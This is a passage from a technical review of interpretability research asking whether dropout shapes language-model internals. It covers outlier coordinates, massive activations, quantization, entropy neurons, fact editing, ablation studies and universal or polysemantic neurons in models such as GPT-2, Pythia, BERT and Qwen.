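Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed these coordinates to Adam because, after ruling out the other candidates, it was the strongest axis-dependent operation they knew of. They allowed that an unidentified mechanism might also contribute. They did not mention dropout, either as a possible cause or as part of the model's training. Calling Adam the strongest remaining operation suggests, but does not establish, that the model had no dropout.

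If the model used dropout, the rotation experiments could not separate dropout's effect from Adam's. In the model with one shared rotation, a residual dropout mask applied before the output was rotated back would act along the blocks' axes, where the outliers appeared. Separating them requires changing only the optimiser.

### Tests of the Adam explanation

In a LessWrong post, Caples and Neuhaus report training the same 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 by the end of training with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout with SGD. They trained the SGD model for about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so its lack of outliers was not a result of learning less.

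Caples and Neuhaus do not mention dropout either, but they describe the two models as identical apart from the optimiser, so dropout alone cannot explain the difference.

Experiments on larger models confirm that the optimiser matters. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) reduced the outliers by raising Adam's ε, which makes it less adaptive. They also replaced AdamW (Adam with a form of weight decay) with SOAP, which runs Adam along rotated axes that it updates during training. In a 125-million-parameter model, this lowered their measure of kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1.

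He et al. calculate kurtosis differently from Elhage et al. They find each coordinate's root-mean-square size over many tokens, then divide the average fourth power of those sizes by the square of their average second power. The result is 1 when all coordinates are equally large, so a value of 3 has no special meaning on this scale.

*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (2025) reports the largest test, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens with Muon instead of Adam. Muon's updates do not depend on the axes in the way Adam's do. The model also had a single scale in each normalisation layer and a learned matrix after the embeddings to spread large values over more coordinates. Its excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,819 for a model trained in the standard way.

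Changing the optimiser alone was not enough. The project's code repository, *Outlier Safe Pre Training* (2025), lists an excess kurtosis of 361 for a model trained with Muon but without the other two changes. That is a fifth of the value with Adam, but still far above the Gaussian value of zero.

Normalisation also matters more than the LayerNorm experiment suggests. Elhage and colleagues replaced one kind of normalisation with another, whereas He and colleagues removed the usual normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable. In two 7-billion-parameter models trained with AdamW, kurtosis rose above 600 with the usual layers and stayed below 10 without them. These results are compatible. LayerNorm's slight preference for certain axes doesn't cause the outliers, but normalisation of any kind seems to let Adam produce much larger ones.

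Attention also helps make single coordinates stand out. In *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in how they moved information between tokens. Models with standard attention developed one dominant coordinate in the residual stream. Models that instead kept a running summary of the text, in which older tokens gradually faded, had weaker outliers.

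*S2D* (2026), which proposes a training method for reducing outliers, describes their extreme magnitudes as "predominantly optimization artifacts". This is a reasonable explanation of why large values collect on single coordinates, but a less convincing one of why the values are large, because normalisation and attention also affect their size.

### Massive activations in Pythia

The most extreme outliers, called massive activations, occur on a few coordinates, mostly at the first token of a text, and their values hardly change from one text to another. Researchers connect them with attention sinks, which are uninformative early tokens that receive a large share of attention. The weights in an attention head must sum to 1 even when no token is useful to attend to, and in that case the weight usually goes to a sink.

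McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tracked these values in their own models and in Pythia's released training checkpoints. The Pythia results are the clearest evidence that outlier coordinates form without dropout. In the 410-million-parameter model, three coordinates accounted for 55% of the squared length of the sink token's vector at step 16,000 and 99% by the end of training, at step 143,000.

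Chance largely determines which coordinates become outliers. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of this model that EleutherAI trained from different random seeds. The three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first version, the eventual top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 and remained so. Researchers should therefore not expect an outlier coordinate to have the same role in a version trained from another seed.

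The study also suggests how Adam keeps these values large. Weight decay shrinks the weights that write to a coordinate, so the coordinate stays large only if the gradient pushes back hard enough. In Pythia, the raw push was about 0.0001, far below the weight decay of 0.01. After Adam divided it by √v, the push on the large coordinates exceeded the decay, while the push on randomly chosen coordinates stayed near zero. This accounts for why large coordinates survive as a group, but it doesn't predict which ones will survive, because those that later collapsed received a similar push.

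Weight decay limits how large massive activations become. When McClendon and colleagues varied it in a 51-million-parameter model, the massive activation's peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak.

These results help explain why removing outlier coordinates from a standard model can ruin it, even though Elhage and colleagues' rotated models had none in their residual streams and performed normally. McClendon and colleagues found that a large vector at the sink token weakens the gradient reaching that token, which may stabilise training. The effect depended on the vector's root-mean-square size, which rotation doesn't change, and not on any one coordinate. A model may therefore benefit from a large vector at the sink token, while Adam causes that vector to lie along a few coordinates.

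### Does dropout change the outliers?

The best controlled evidence comes from research on quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, such as 8-bit integers, to save memory and computation. Outliers make this difficult. If the largest value in a token's vector is 60 and the program divides the range from −60 to 60 into 254 equal steps, each step is about 0.47, so a value of 0.2 rounds to zero.

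In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained four 6-billion-parameter models that differed only in dropout rate. They applied dropout to the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, as in GPT-2, but not to the embeddings. They then quantized the weights and activations to 8 bits and compared scores on eight tasks.

| Dropout rate | Average score before quantization | Average score after | Average relative change | Outlier coordinates |
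|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.93 | 66.11 | +0.3% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 64.96 | 65.14 | +0.3% | 2 |
| 0.4 | 64.17 | 63.98 | −0.3% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 51.17 | 50.93 | −0.6% | 1 |

Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that more dropout makes quantization more damaging, but the trend in their results is weak. Quantization had the same effect at dropout rates of 0 and 0.1, slightly improving both models' scores. Even at 0.8, a rate that badly harmed the model before quantization, quantization lowered the score by only about half a percent. Reducing weight decay from 0.1 to 0.001 had a larger effect, with a drop of 1.4% after quantization. They trained only one model at each dropout rate, so chance could explain much of the pattern.

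The outlier counts in the table do not follow the damage, and they depend heavily on the definition. Dettmers's definition requires a coordinate to exceed 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and for more than 6% of tokens. None of the 6-billion-parameter models had any outliers by that standard. When Ahmadian and colleagues lowered the threshold to 4.2, the four models in the table still had none. The counts above come from a relative rule, which looks for values more than four standard deviations above the average for that token. (The model without dropout appears in the outlier results under its number format and weight decay, but its task scores identify it.)

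Across all their models, Ahmadian and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of outliers and the damage from quantization. Their fully trained 410-million-parameter model had 55 outlier coordinates by the relative rule, yet quantization lowered its average score by less than 1%. They counted outliers much more strictly than Elhage and colleagues, who included any coordinate that crossed the threshold even once in a layer. Ahmadian's count of two and Elhage's count of 20 to 60 therefore do not mean that one model had far fewer outliers than the other.

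Another matched comparison by He and colleagues suggests the opposite. They took an existing recipe for the 125-million-parameter version of OPT, which Meta had trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, and removed dropout while keeping the other settings the same. They did this for three architectures, including one with gated attention, which changes the attention heads to reduce outliers.

| Architecture | Kurtosis with dropout | Kurtosis without | Perplexity added by quantization, with dropout | Perplexity added, without |
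|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.6 | 46.7 | 47.4 | 90.4 |
| Gated attention | 4.5 | 28.8 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| No standard normalisation layers | 3.6 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Removing dropout raised the kurtosis two- to sixfold in all three cases and made quantization more damaging. The perplexity figures for the standard architecture are unreliable because they varied widely with the text sample used to set up the quantization. The kurtosis figures are more informative, though He and colleagues do not report repeating the training runs with different seeds.

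Dropout may have reduced the outliers because spreading a large value over many coordinates usually reduces the noise in what a later layer reads, as in the single-feature calculation. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The two studies are hard to reconcile in detail because they differ in model size by a factor of almost 50, use different 16-bit number formats during training, and measure outliers differently. One found that dropout at ordinary rates left the number of outliers unchanged, and the other that dropout made them less extreme. Neither found that outliers need dropout, so the privileged coordinates in GPT-2's residual stream are poor evidence that dropout aligned the model's features with the axes, as heavy dropout did in some toy models.

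### BERT's dependence on two coordinates

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found that BERT relies on individual coordinates, even though Google trained it with a dropout rate of 0.1. Training with missing coordinates could have taught the model not to rely on any one of them.

BERT applies LayerNorm at the end of each layer, multiplying each coordinate by a learned scale and adding a learned bias. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for coordinates whose scale and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in half the layers or more. Only two of BERT-base's 768 coordinates, 308 and 381, met this standard. Setting their scales and biases to zero in all 12 layers changes 48 weights, less than 0.0001% of the model, and makes both coordinates zero after every layer.

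They measured the loss on masked words in Wikipedia text, and compared the outliers with an equal number of other coordinates chosen at random. They applied the same test to larger and smaller models in the BERT family, loosening the criteria slightly for two of them:

| Model | Weights set to zero | Loss of full model | Loss without random coordinates | Loss without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
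| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Much of the damage came from removing the same coordinate in layer after layer, not just from removing large weights. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the same number of weights in BERT-base by choosing the largest biases wherever they occurred, the loss rose only to 3.42.

GPT-2 seemed more robust when only one coordinate was disabled. Disabling the most important coordinate in GPT-2 large raised its loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six together increased its perplexity more than 300-fold.

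Dropout had not trained BERT to tolerate this kind of damage, because LayerNorm applies its scale and bias after the residual dropout masks. Even if a mask removes everything a block would have written to coordinate 308, the coordinate keeps its earlier value and then receives its usual bias. BERT therefore never trained with that coordinate fixed at zero after every layer. The result shows that GPT-2-style dropout does not prevent dependence on single coordinates, though masking the stream itself at the end of every layer might.

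BERT could be fine-tuned to work without the outlier coordinates. On STS-B, a test of how well a model judges the similarity of two sentences, disabling both coordinates after fine-tuning lowered the score by 44.1 points. Disabling them before fine-tuning, which let the model adapt, lowered it by only 1.6.

Setting a coordinate to zero may also exaggerate how much information it carries. Nazari and colleagues tested this in their 1.3-billion-parameter model with standard attention. Setting the dominant coordinate to zero in the input to the attention blocks raised perplexity by 2,765%, but replacing it with its average over tokens raised perplexity by only 7.9%. The attention heads relied mainly on a nearly constant value, so the coordinate was essential to the model's performance but revealed very little about the text. Kovaleva and colleagues did not try average values in BERT, so its two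 outliers may have worked in the same way.

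## What changes inside a model when only dropout is switched on or off?

In matched pairs of small language models, dropout weakens some of the directions through which the residual stream affects the output. It also makes facts harder to change with one editing method, but not with another. Neither comparison included tests of how interpretable individual neurons were or how well each model performed with neurons removed. Researchers have tested both in image networks, where dropout's effect seems to depend on which layer it acts on.

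### Directions that the output ignores

In its last step, a transformer multiplies the normalised residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 small, this turns 768 coordinates into 50,257 scores, called logits, which the model converts into probabilities.

The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small has 768 singular values, one for each of 768 input directions at right angles to one another. Each singular value is the length of the output that a vector of length 1 in that direction produces. Directions with singular values near zero form an effective null space, where the model can write a large value with little direct effect on the logits.

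For example, suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose unembedding rows are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, −1). The unit vector (0.71, 0.71) gives logits of about (1.4, 2.8, −1.4), so its singular value is about 3.5, while the unit vector (0.71, −0.71) gives three zeros.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix has an effective null space. Its singular values drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th of 768, which leaves about a dozen directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. Some MLP neurons in the last layer have unusually large output weights and write almost entirely to these directions. Weight decay would normally shrink such weights, so the neurons presumably do something useful.

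Gurnee and colleagues had named them entropy neurons because they change how spread out the model's predictions are. They act through the final LayerNorm, which rescales the stream to a standard size. Suppose the part of the stream that affects the logits has length 5, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 8.7 in the unembedding's null space. The total length becomes about 10, so after LayerNorm the part that affects the logits is half as large as it would have been. Logits of (4, 2, 0) become (2, 1, 0), and the probability of the top token falls from 87% to 67%. The neuron makes the model less confident without changing the ranking of the tokens.

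When a passage repeats, GPT-2 small tends to be very sure of the next token, and one of its neurons reduces that confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues kept the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average during the repeat, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%.

### The Pythia 160M pair

Stolfo and colleagues compared the unembedding matrices of two versions of Pythia 160M, which they describe as identical except for dropout on the residual stream. The version trained with dropout generally had lower singular values. The gap was larger for about the ten smallest values, so the dropout version had a more marked null space.

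They had expected this because dropout favors storing information redundantly. The two-coordinate example shows how redundancy could create a null space. If both coordinates hold the same value and every token's logit weights them equally, the difference between the coordinates has no effect on the logits.

The gap among the smallest singular values is better evidence for this than the overall drop, because halving every entry of the matrix would halve all its singular values without making the output ignore any new direction. The evidence also comes from only one pair of models, and the appendix that reports it doesn't give the dropout rate.

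Stolfo and colleagues infer that entropy neurons are more common in models trained with dropout, but they did not count these neurons in either version of the model. Entropy neurons write to the null space, but a more pronounced null space doesn't show that more neurons write to it.

Dropout might even make the null space slightly harder to use. At a rate of 0.1, masking a vector spread over all 768 coordinates adds noise about a third as long as the vector. Nearly all of that noise falls outside the null space, so it passes through the unembedding to the logits, although the effect on any one logit would be small. The problem would disappear if the null space aligned with a few individual coordinates. The appendix suggests that dropout aligns information with a particular basis, but doesn't report whether the null directions align with individual coordinates.

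Evidence from other models also complicates the inference. Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's effect passes through the final LayerNorm. They replaced the neuron's value with its average and recorded the change in loss, then repeated this with LayerNorm's scaling factor held fixed. If, for example, the loss changes by 0.010 in the first case and 0.002 in the second, LayerNorm accounts for 80% of the effect.

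For entropy neurons, the share was about 80% in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Google's Gemma. These figures suggest that a model can develop strong entropy neurons without dropout, because Llama 2's share is about the same as GPT-2's and Meta probably trained Llama 2 without dropout, as it did the first Llama. Dropout could still contribute to the gap between GPT-2 and Pythia, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell from these figures.

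### Does dropout store several copies of a fact?

Liu and colleagues, whose models were more capable without dropout, also tested how easily they could edit facts in their BERT models. They suspected that dropout, by discouraging co-adaptation, leads a model to learn several independent routes to the same fact. One route might respond to "The capital of France is" and another to "France is governed from". An edit that changed only one route would then fail on some phrasings.

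They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. The facts came from ParaRel, a data set that expresses each relation in many ways. They shuffled the objects within each relation, so that France's capital might become Rome. They then trained the edits on some phrasings and tested them on others. Dropout was off during editing for both models.

One of their two editing methods, MEND, changes the model's weights. Ordinary fine-tuning would compute the gradient that makes "Rome" more likely and move the weights accordingly, which can disturb unrelated facts. MEND trains a small second network to adjust the gradient first. This network receives the activations entering a layer and the gradient at the layer's output, and produces a change to the layer's weights. Its training minimises

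c L_edit + L_loc.

L_edit is low when the model gives the new answer a high probability. L_loc measures how much the predictions on unrelated facts have changed, and c sets the balance between the two. The second network starts by passing the gradient through unchanged, so any improvement over fine-tuning comes from what it has learned.

The other method, ReFT, leaves the weights alone and changes a hidden vector h while the model is running:

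h becomes h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

The rows of R are four orthogonal directions. Rh gives the current values of h along those directions, and ReFT replaces them with Wh + b, where W and b are learned, leaving the rest of h unchanged. Liu and colleagues applied this at the first and last tokens in layers 4, 6, 8 and 11, training a separate edit for each concept.

After enough pretraining, MEND edits succeeded more often on the BERT models trained without dropout. The difference was statistically significant across five seeds, though Liu and colleagues call these models only "slightly more editable". They found no significant difference for ReFT. They suggest that dropout had produced "multiple independent copies of facts", and that this matters less to ReFT because it makes its edits in separate directions.

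### Easier editing is weak evidence of localised storage

MEND could still edit a fact that a model stores in several copies. The gradient reaches every route that contributes to the answer, so MEND can change several copies at once if they are in the layers it edits. Copies would cause trouble if they were in other layers or responded only to phrasings that the editing examples didn't cover. The paper doesn't list the layers that MEND edited, so it's hard to judge how likely these problems are.

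A single copy spread over many neurons could also be hard to edit, because MEND would have to make many small changes, each of which might disturb other facts. The result therefore doesn't distinguish several compact copies from one diffuse copy. Ablating neurons would affect the two very differently, since removing one compact copy would leave the others intact, while removing part of a diffuse copy would weaken it a little.

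Another possible explanation is the difference in ability. The model without dropout predicted text better, so it may also have been better at recognising two phrasings of the same question. An edit learned from one phrasing would then carry over more reliably to another, wherever the model stores the fact. The advantage appeared only after enough pretraining, which fits this explanation as well as the one about copies. Comparing the models at equal loss, for example by using an earlier checkpoint of the better one, would help distinguish the two explanations.

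ReFT results are weaker evidence about how a model stores facts, because ReFT overwrites part of a hidden vector regardless of how the weights produced it. It could work equally well on both models whether each stores its facts in one place or in several.

BERT's dropout, like GPT-2's, normally doesn't mask MLP neurons, so it does little to make neurons in the same layer duplicate one another. If dropout did produce extra copies of facts, I would expect them to be in different blocks.

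A direct test would be to find the neurons that contribute to a fact, remove them, and check whether the model trained with dropout is more likely to still produce the fact. Liu and colleagues chose not to use such probes. They cite evidence that the results depend heavily on the input and do not cleanly isolate stored knowledge, including a paper by Hase and others on "surprising differences" between locating facts and editing them. This is a fair reason to distrust the probes, but it also undermines the inference from editing. If locating a fact with a causal test is a poor guide to how to edit it, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact is stored.

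### Ablating units in matched image networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) examined copying more directly in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They argued that a network could withstand dropout by copying information to several units, but would make only as many copies as the dropout rate required. Ablating more units than that should still cause damage.

They tested this on small MNIST networks trained with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some learned the true labels and others learned random labels, which a network can only memorise. Both kinds lost little training accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point the memorising networks soon got worse, as predicted. The networks with true labels lost much less accuracy and were about equally robust at all three rates. Much of that robustness may have come from what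 they had learned rather than from dropout, but the comparison included no network trained without dropout.

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) trained two versions of SqueezeNet, one with dropout and one without, to classify faces by gender. SqueezeNet is a small image network with 2,976 filters. Each filter detects one pattern anywhere in the image and is roughly equivalent to a neuron. The dropout version, which dropped half of its filters on each training pass, reached 95% accuracy, compared with 98% for the version without dropout.

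They ranked the filters by Shapley value, a filter's average contribution to accuracy across many combinations of the other filters. To ablate a filter, they fixed its output at its average. Removing almost half of the filters, starting with the least valuable, did little harm to the network trained with dropout. Removing valuable filters also harmed it less than the network trained without dropout, but removing the top 30, about 1% of the total, still destroyed its performance. Training with half the filters missing had not made every filter replaceable, perhaps because random masks almost never remove exactly those 30.

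### Dropout can make units less interpretable

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured ablation damage and interpretability in two matched versions of AlexNet, an older image network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. The standard version had dropout only in its later, fully connected layers. The other also dropped half the units in the fifth convolutional layer, and was 2% less accurate.

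Individual units in the standard version were specialised. Removing one that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23%. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. Zhou and colleagues scored a unit's interpretability by how closely the image regions that activated it matched regions that people had labelled with concepts such as "bed".

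With dropout on the fifth layer, removing a unit from that layer did much less damage to the class it affected most, and far fewer units there matched a recognisable concept. Dropout had spread the information about each class over many units, which made the network more robust and its individual units less meaningful. An argument that dropout makes models redundant therefore does not support the claim that it makes neurons interpretable. By contrast, when Srivastava and colleagues inspected their digit networks by eye, dropout at the same rate seemed to make units more recognisable.

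In the fourth layer, which had no dropout of its own, removing a unit did more damage than before. Zhou and colleagues describe this as compensation. *Network Dissection* (2017) reports a similar pattern after removing dropout from AlexNet's fully connected layers. Without dropout, the last convolutional layer before them had more units that detected textures but fewer that detected objects.

In both experiments, dropout seems to have made units more specialised in the layer just before the one it masked. If this holds more generally, dropout could make GPT-2's neurons more specialised too, since they feed into a block output that dropout masks. The analogy is loose, however, because residual dropout adds very little noise to any one neuron's contribution, while dropping half the units in a layer is much more disruptive.

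Results from smaller networks are mixed. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) finds that dropout increases redundancy and reduces reliance on individual neurons. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) finds that an MNIST network's hidden layer was much less distributed with dropout, apparently because smaller groups of neurons had to carry the information needed to make a prediction. Both findings could be right, because a network can store several copies of the same information, each in very few neurons, as in the duplicated local codes that Gale and colleagues found.

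### A word-tagging experiment behind a broader claim

The 2021 survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* attributes the redundancy of language models partly to dropout. Its example of models that differ only in dropout comes from *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), which studies networks much smaller than language models.

Li and colleagues trained small networks on pretrained 50-coordinate word vectors for tasks such as identifying parts of speech. They set one input coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the network's predictions worsened. With GloVe vectors, coordinate 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, coordinate 26 became dominant. Training with dropout made the networks rely far less on both coordinates, except when predicting word frequency, which both track closely.

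The word vectors in this comparison were the same, and only the networks that read them differed, although the survey describes it as a GloVe model trained with and without dropout. Those networks did just as well after retraining without the two coordinates, so the vectors already contained redundant information, and dropout changed how evenly the networks used it.

The survey also cites work in which 85% of the neurons in pretrained models were redundant. Measuring how much of that redundancy dropout caused would require a comparison with matched models trained without it.

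### The language-model pairs that exist

Several groups have compared language models that differ only in dropout, and some of them looked at more than the models' abilities:

| Models | Dropout compared | What researchers examined inside |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M (Stolfo and colleagues) | Residual dropout on or off, rate not given | Singular values of the unembedding |
| BERT (Liu and colleagues) | 0 and 0.1 | How easily facts could be edited |
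| Pythia 160M and 1.4B (Liu and colleagues) | 0 and 0.3; also 0.15 for the larger model | Ability only |
| 6-billion-parameter models (Ahmadian and colleagues) | 0 to 0.8 | Outlier coordinates |
| 125-million-parameter models based on OPT (He and colleagues) | 0 and 0.1 | Outlier coordinates |
| 0.6-billion-parameter models (Gao and colleagues) | On or off for MLP neurons | Ability only |
| Model the size of GPT-2 small (Thomas) | 0 and 0.1 | Ability only |
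| Models of about 50 million parameters (Hillier and colleagues) | 0 and 0.1 | Agreement between training gradients |

No published study appears to have scored the interpretability of neurons, or compared the effects of ablating them, in two language models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

Some of the models needed for such a study are already public. Liu and colleagues released their pretrained models, and EleutherAI released two further versions of Pythia 160M, *pythia-160m-alldropout* and *pythia-160m-attndropout*. Judging by the names, the first uses dropout throughout and the second only on attention weights. If so, comparing the two would isolate the effect of dropout on the embeddings and block outputs, and comparing the second with the standard Pythia 160M would isolate the effect of attention dropout.

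EleutherAI provides no model card for the attention-only version, and the files for both versions consist only of weights, a configuration and the tokenizer. Before relying on these models, a researcher would need to confirm the dropout rate and check that the training data, seed and number of steps match.

Even a well-documented Pythia pair would test only GPT-2-style dropout, because Pythia has no setting for dropout on the MLP's hidden layer. To test whether dropping neurons makes them more interpretable, researchers would need models like those of Gao and colleagues, which differ in whether dropout removes the neurons themselves.

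## Are individual neurons interpretable in models trained without dropout?

Many neurons in models trained without dropout seem to be interpretable. The strongest recent claims for interpretable neurons are about Qwen and Llama models, which their developers probably trained without dropout. In the closest comparison across model families, Pythia 160M had about the same share of recurring neurons as GPT-2 medium. But these models differ in many ways besides dropout, and researchers disagree about what counts as an interpretable neuron, so the comparisons can't show whether dropout would have made the neurons easier or harder to interpret.

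### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues expected a neuron that several models learn independently to be more likely to have a single meaning. As described earlier, they compared each neuron's best match in the other models with its best match among random mixtures of those models' neurons. They call the difference excess correlation. If ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i and neuron j of another model m, over 100 million tokens, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is the same for a random mixture, then

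excess correlation of i = average over m of (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ).

If a neuron's best matches in the other models average 0.85 and the best random mixtures average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary.

These neurons, counted earlier, make up 1.23% of those in GPT-2 medium, 1.26% in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. (For GPT-2 medium the paper also gives a count of 1,253 out of 98,304, which is 1.27%.) The GPT-2 replications had dropout on their block outputs, and Pythia had none. Yet GPT-2 medium and Pythia have nearly equal percentages, while the two GPT-2 models are almost 3 percentage points apart. If that kind of dropout made neurons much more likely to recur, both GPT-2 models should have clearly higher percentages than Pythia, but only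 GPT-2 small does.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons. That would explain the gap between the two GPT-2 models, but not why Pythia 160M resembles the larger one. Pythia 160M has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream, just like GPT-2 small. It has more parameters mainly because it uses separate input and output token matrices, while GPT-2 uses one matrix for both. So something other than size separates GPT-2 small from Pythia 160M. It could be dropout or any other difference between them.

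The universal neurons tended to have large weights and a strongly negative bias, so they were usually inactive but occasionally activated strongly, as one would expect of neurons that each detect one specific thing. The inputs to the other neurons' activation functions were usually close to Gaussian.

To find out what the universal neurons in GPT-2 medium respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand, then wrote several hundred automated tests. The most common type fires on a particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, they found a neuron that fires most strongly on the letter by itself and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to a comma in the previous token, negation, plurals, medical text, or places in Canada.

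In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, many neurons raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. These neurons become more common from about the middle of the model until the last few layers, where neurons that lower the probability of such a set outnumber them. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The Pythia models were trained without dropout, so this pattern can develop without it.

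However, the share of universal neurons is not an estimate of the share of interpretable ones. A neuron could have a clear meaning in one model and no counterpart in another, for example because the second model splits the same subject between two neurons.

### Near-duplicate neurons

Many universal neurons had near duplicates in the same model. The duplicates are puzzling because one neuron with twice the output weights could have the same effect as two. Gurnee and colleagues doubted that dropout was the cause, because dropout never removes a neuron in these models.

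Weight decay is another of the five explanations. It penalises the sum of the squared lengths of a neuron's input and output weights. If the input weights have length 1 and the output weights have length 2, that sum is 1 + 4 = 5. Two copies with the same input weights, but output weights of length 1, would together produce the same output and reduce the sum to 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Because each copy needs its own input weights, copying reduces the sum only when the original neuron's output weights are more than about 1.4 times as long as its input weights.

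The duplicates might also be leftovers that were useful earlier in training. Gurnee and colleagues favour two other explanations, that the duplicates differ on rarer features and that averaging them reduces independent errors. Averaging four estimates with independent errors of equal size would halve the typical error. Gurnee and colleagues also found several neurons that raise the probability of a year and several others that lower it, as one might expect if the model averages their estimates.

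The comparison with Pythia gives another reason to doubt that dropout is the main cause. GPT-2 small had more neurons with similar weights than GPT-2 medium or Pythia, which fits its larger share of universal neurons. If residual dropout produced the duplicates, GPT-2 medium should have had the same excess. This evidence is weak because it rests on one model of each kind, but it agrees with the calculation that residual dropout does little to favor duplicate neurons within a layer.

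### What happens without the universal neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou et al., 2025) tested whether these neurons matter to the model's predictions, using the same family of GPT-2 small replications at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.71% over that period, and more than 80% of those universal at one checkpoint still were at the next. The share depends heavily on the cutoff used. At the last checkpoint, it was 11.33% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.41% with a cutoff of 0.6.

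Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the other neurons barely changed them. The universal neurons in the first layer mattered far more than those in later layers.

The second result is surprising because the non-universal neurons make up about 94% of the total. It would be easier to believe if the comparison group had been as small as the universal group, but Nandan and colleagues describe removing every non-universal neuron and do not explain why the model would still work. The experiment supports the claim that universal neurons are important, but I wouldn't use it to argue that the rest are dispensable. It also provides no evidence about dropout, because all five models come from one family and share a training recipe.

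### The evidence that most neurons are polysemantic

The best-known polysemantic neuron, from an image network, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Two results from 2023 suggested that language models were full of such neurons. Cammarata cites both in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues against the conclusion researchers drew from them.

Anthropic studied a small one-layer model and scored its neurons for interpretability on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the neurons in smaller models. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a GPT-2 neuron that GPT-4 explained as responding to words related to the military. By the project's most generous measure, about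 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 with dropout, yet this method found very few interpretable neurons in it. GPT-2-style dropout is therefore probably not enough to make most neurons easy to explain with 2023 methods.

Gurnee and colleagues also took their low percentages as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does. Some researchers still hold this view. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemanticity as widespread. It uses several AI agents to split a neuron's activations into groups with separate meanings, and reports that the resulting explanations predict the neuron's activity much better than a single explanation.

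*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as in the earlier example of two features along the diagonals. Evidence against superposition therefore doesn't establish that individual neurons are interpretable.

### Neurons in Qwen

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, audited neurons in Qwen3-32B. Qwen3's MLP blocks are gated, like Llama's, so a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "neuron pole" and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

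Counting this way gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons would. A neuron that has one role when its activation is positive and another when it is negative counts as two successes, even though the neuron as a whole has no single role. The distinction would hardly matter in GPT-2, because its activation function, GELU, never goes below about −0.17.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to neurons that extend one concept step by step during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated. Other cases came from faulty tools. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also seemed to fire on unrelated text because the tool looked only at the preceding words. Closer inspection showed that the next word was often "boat".

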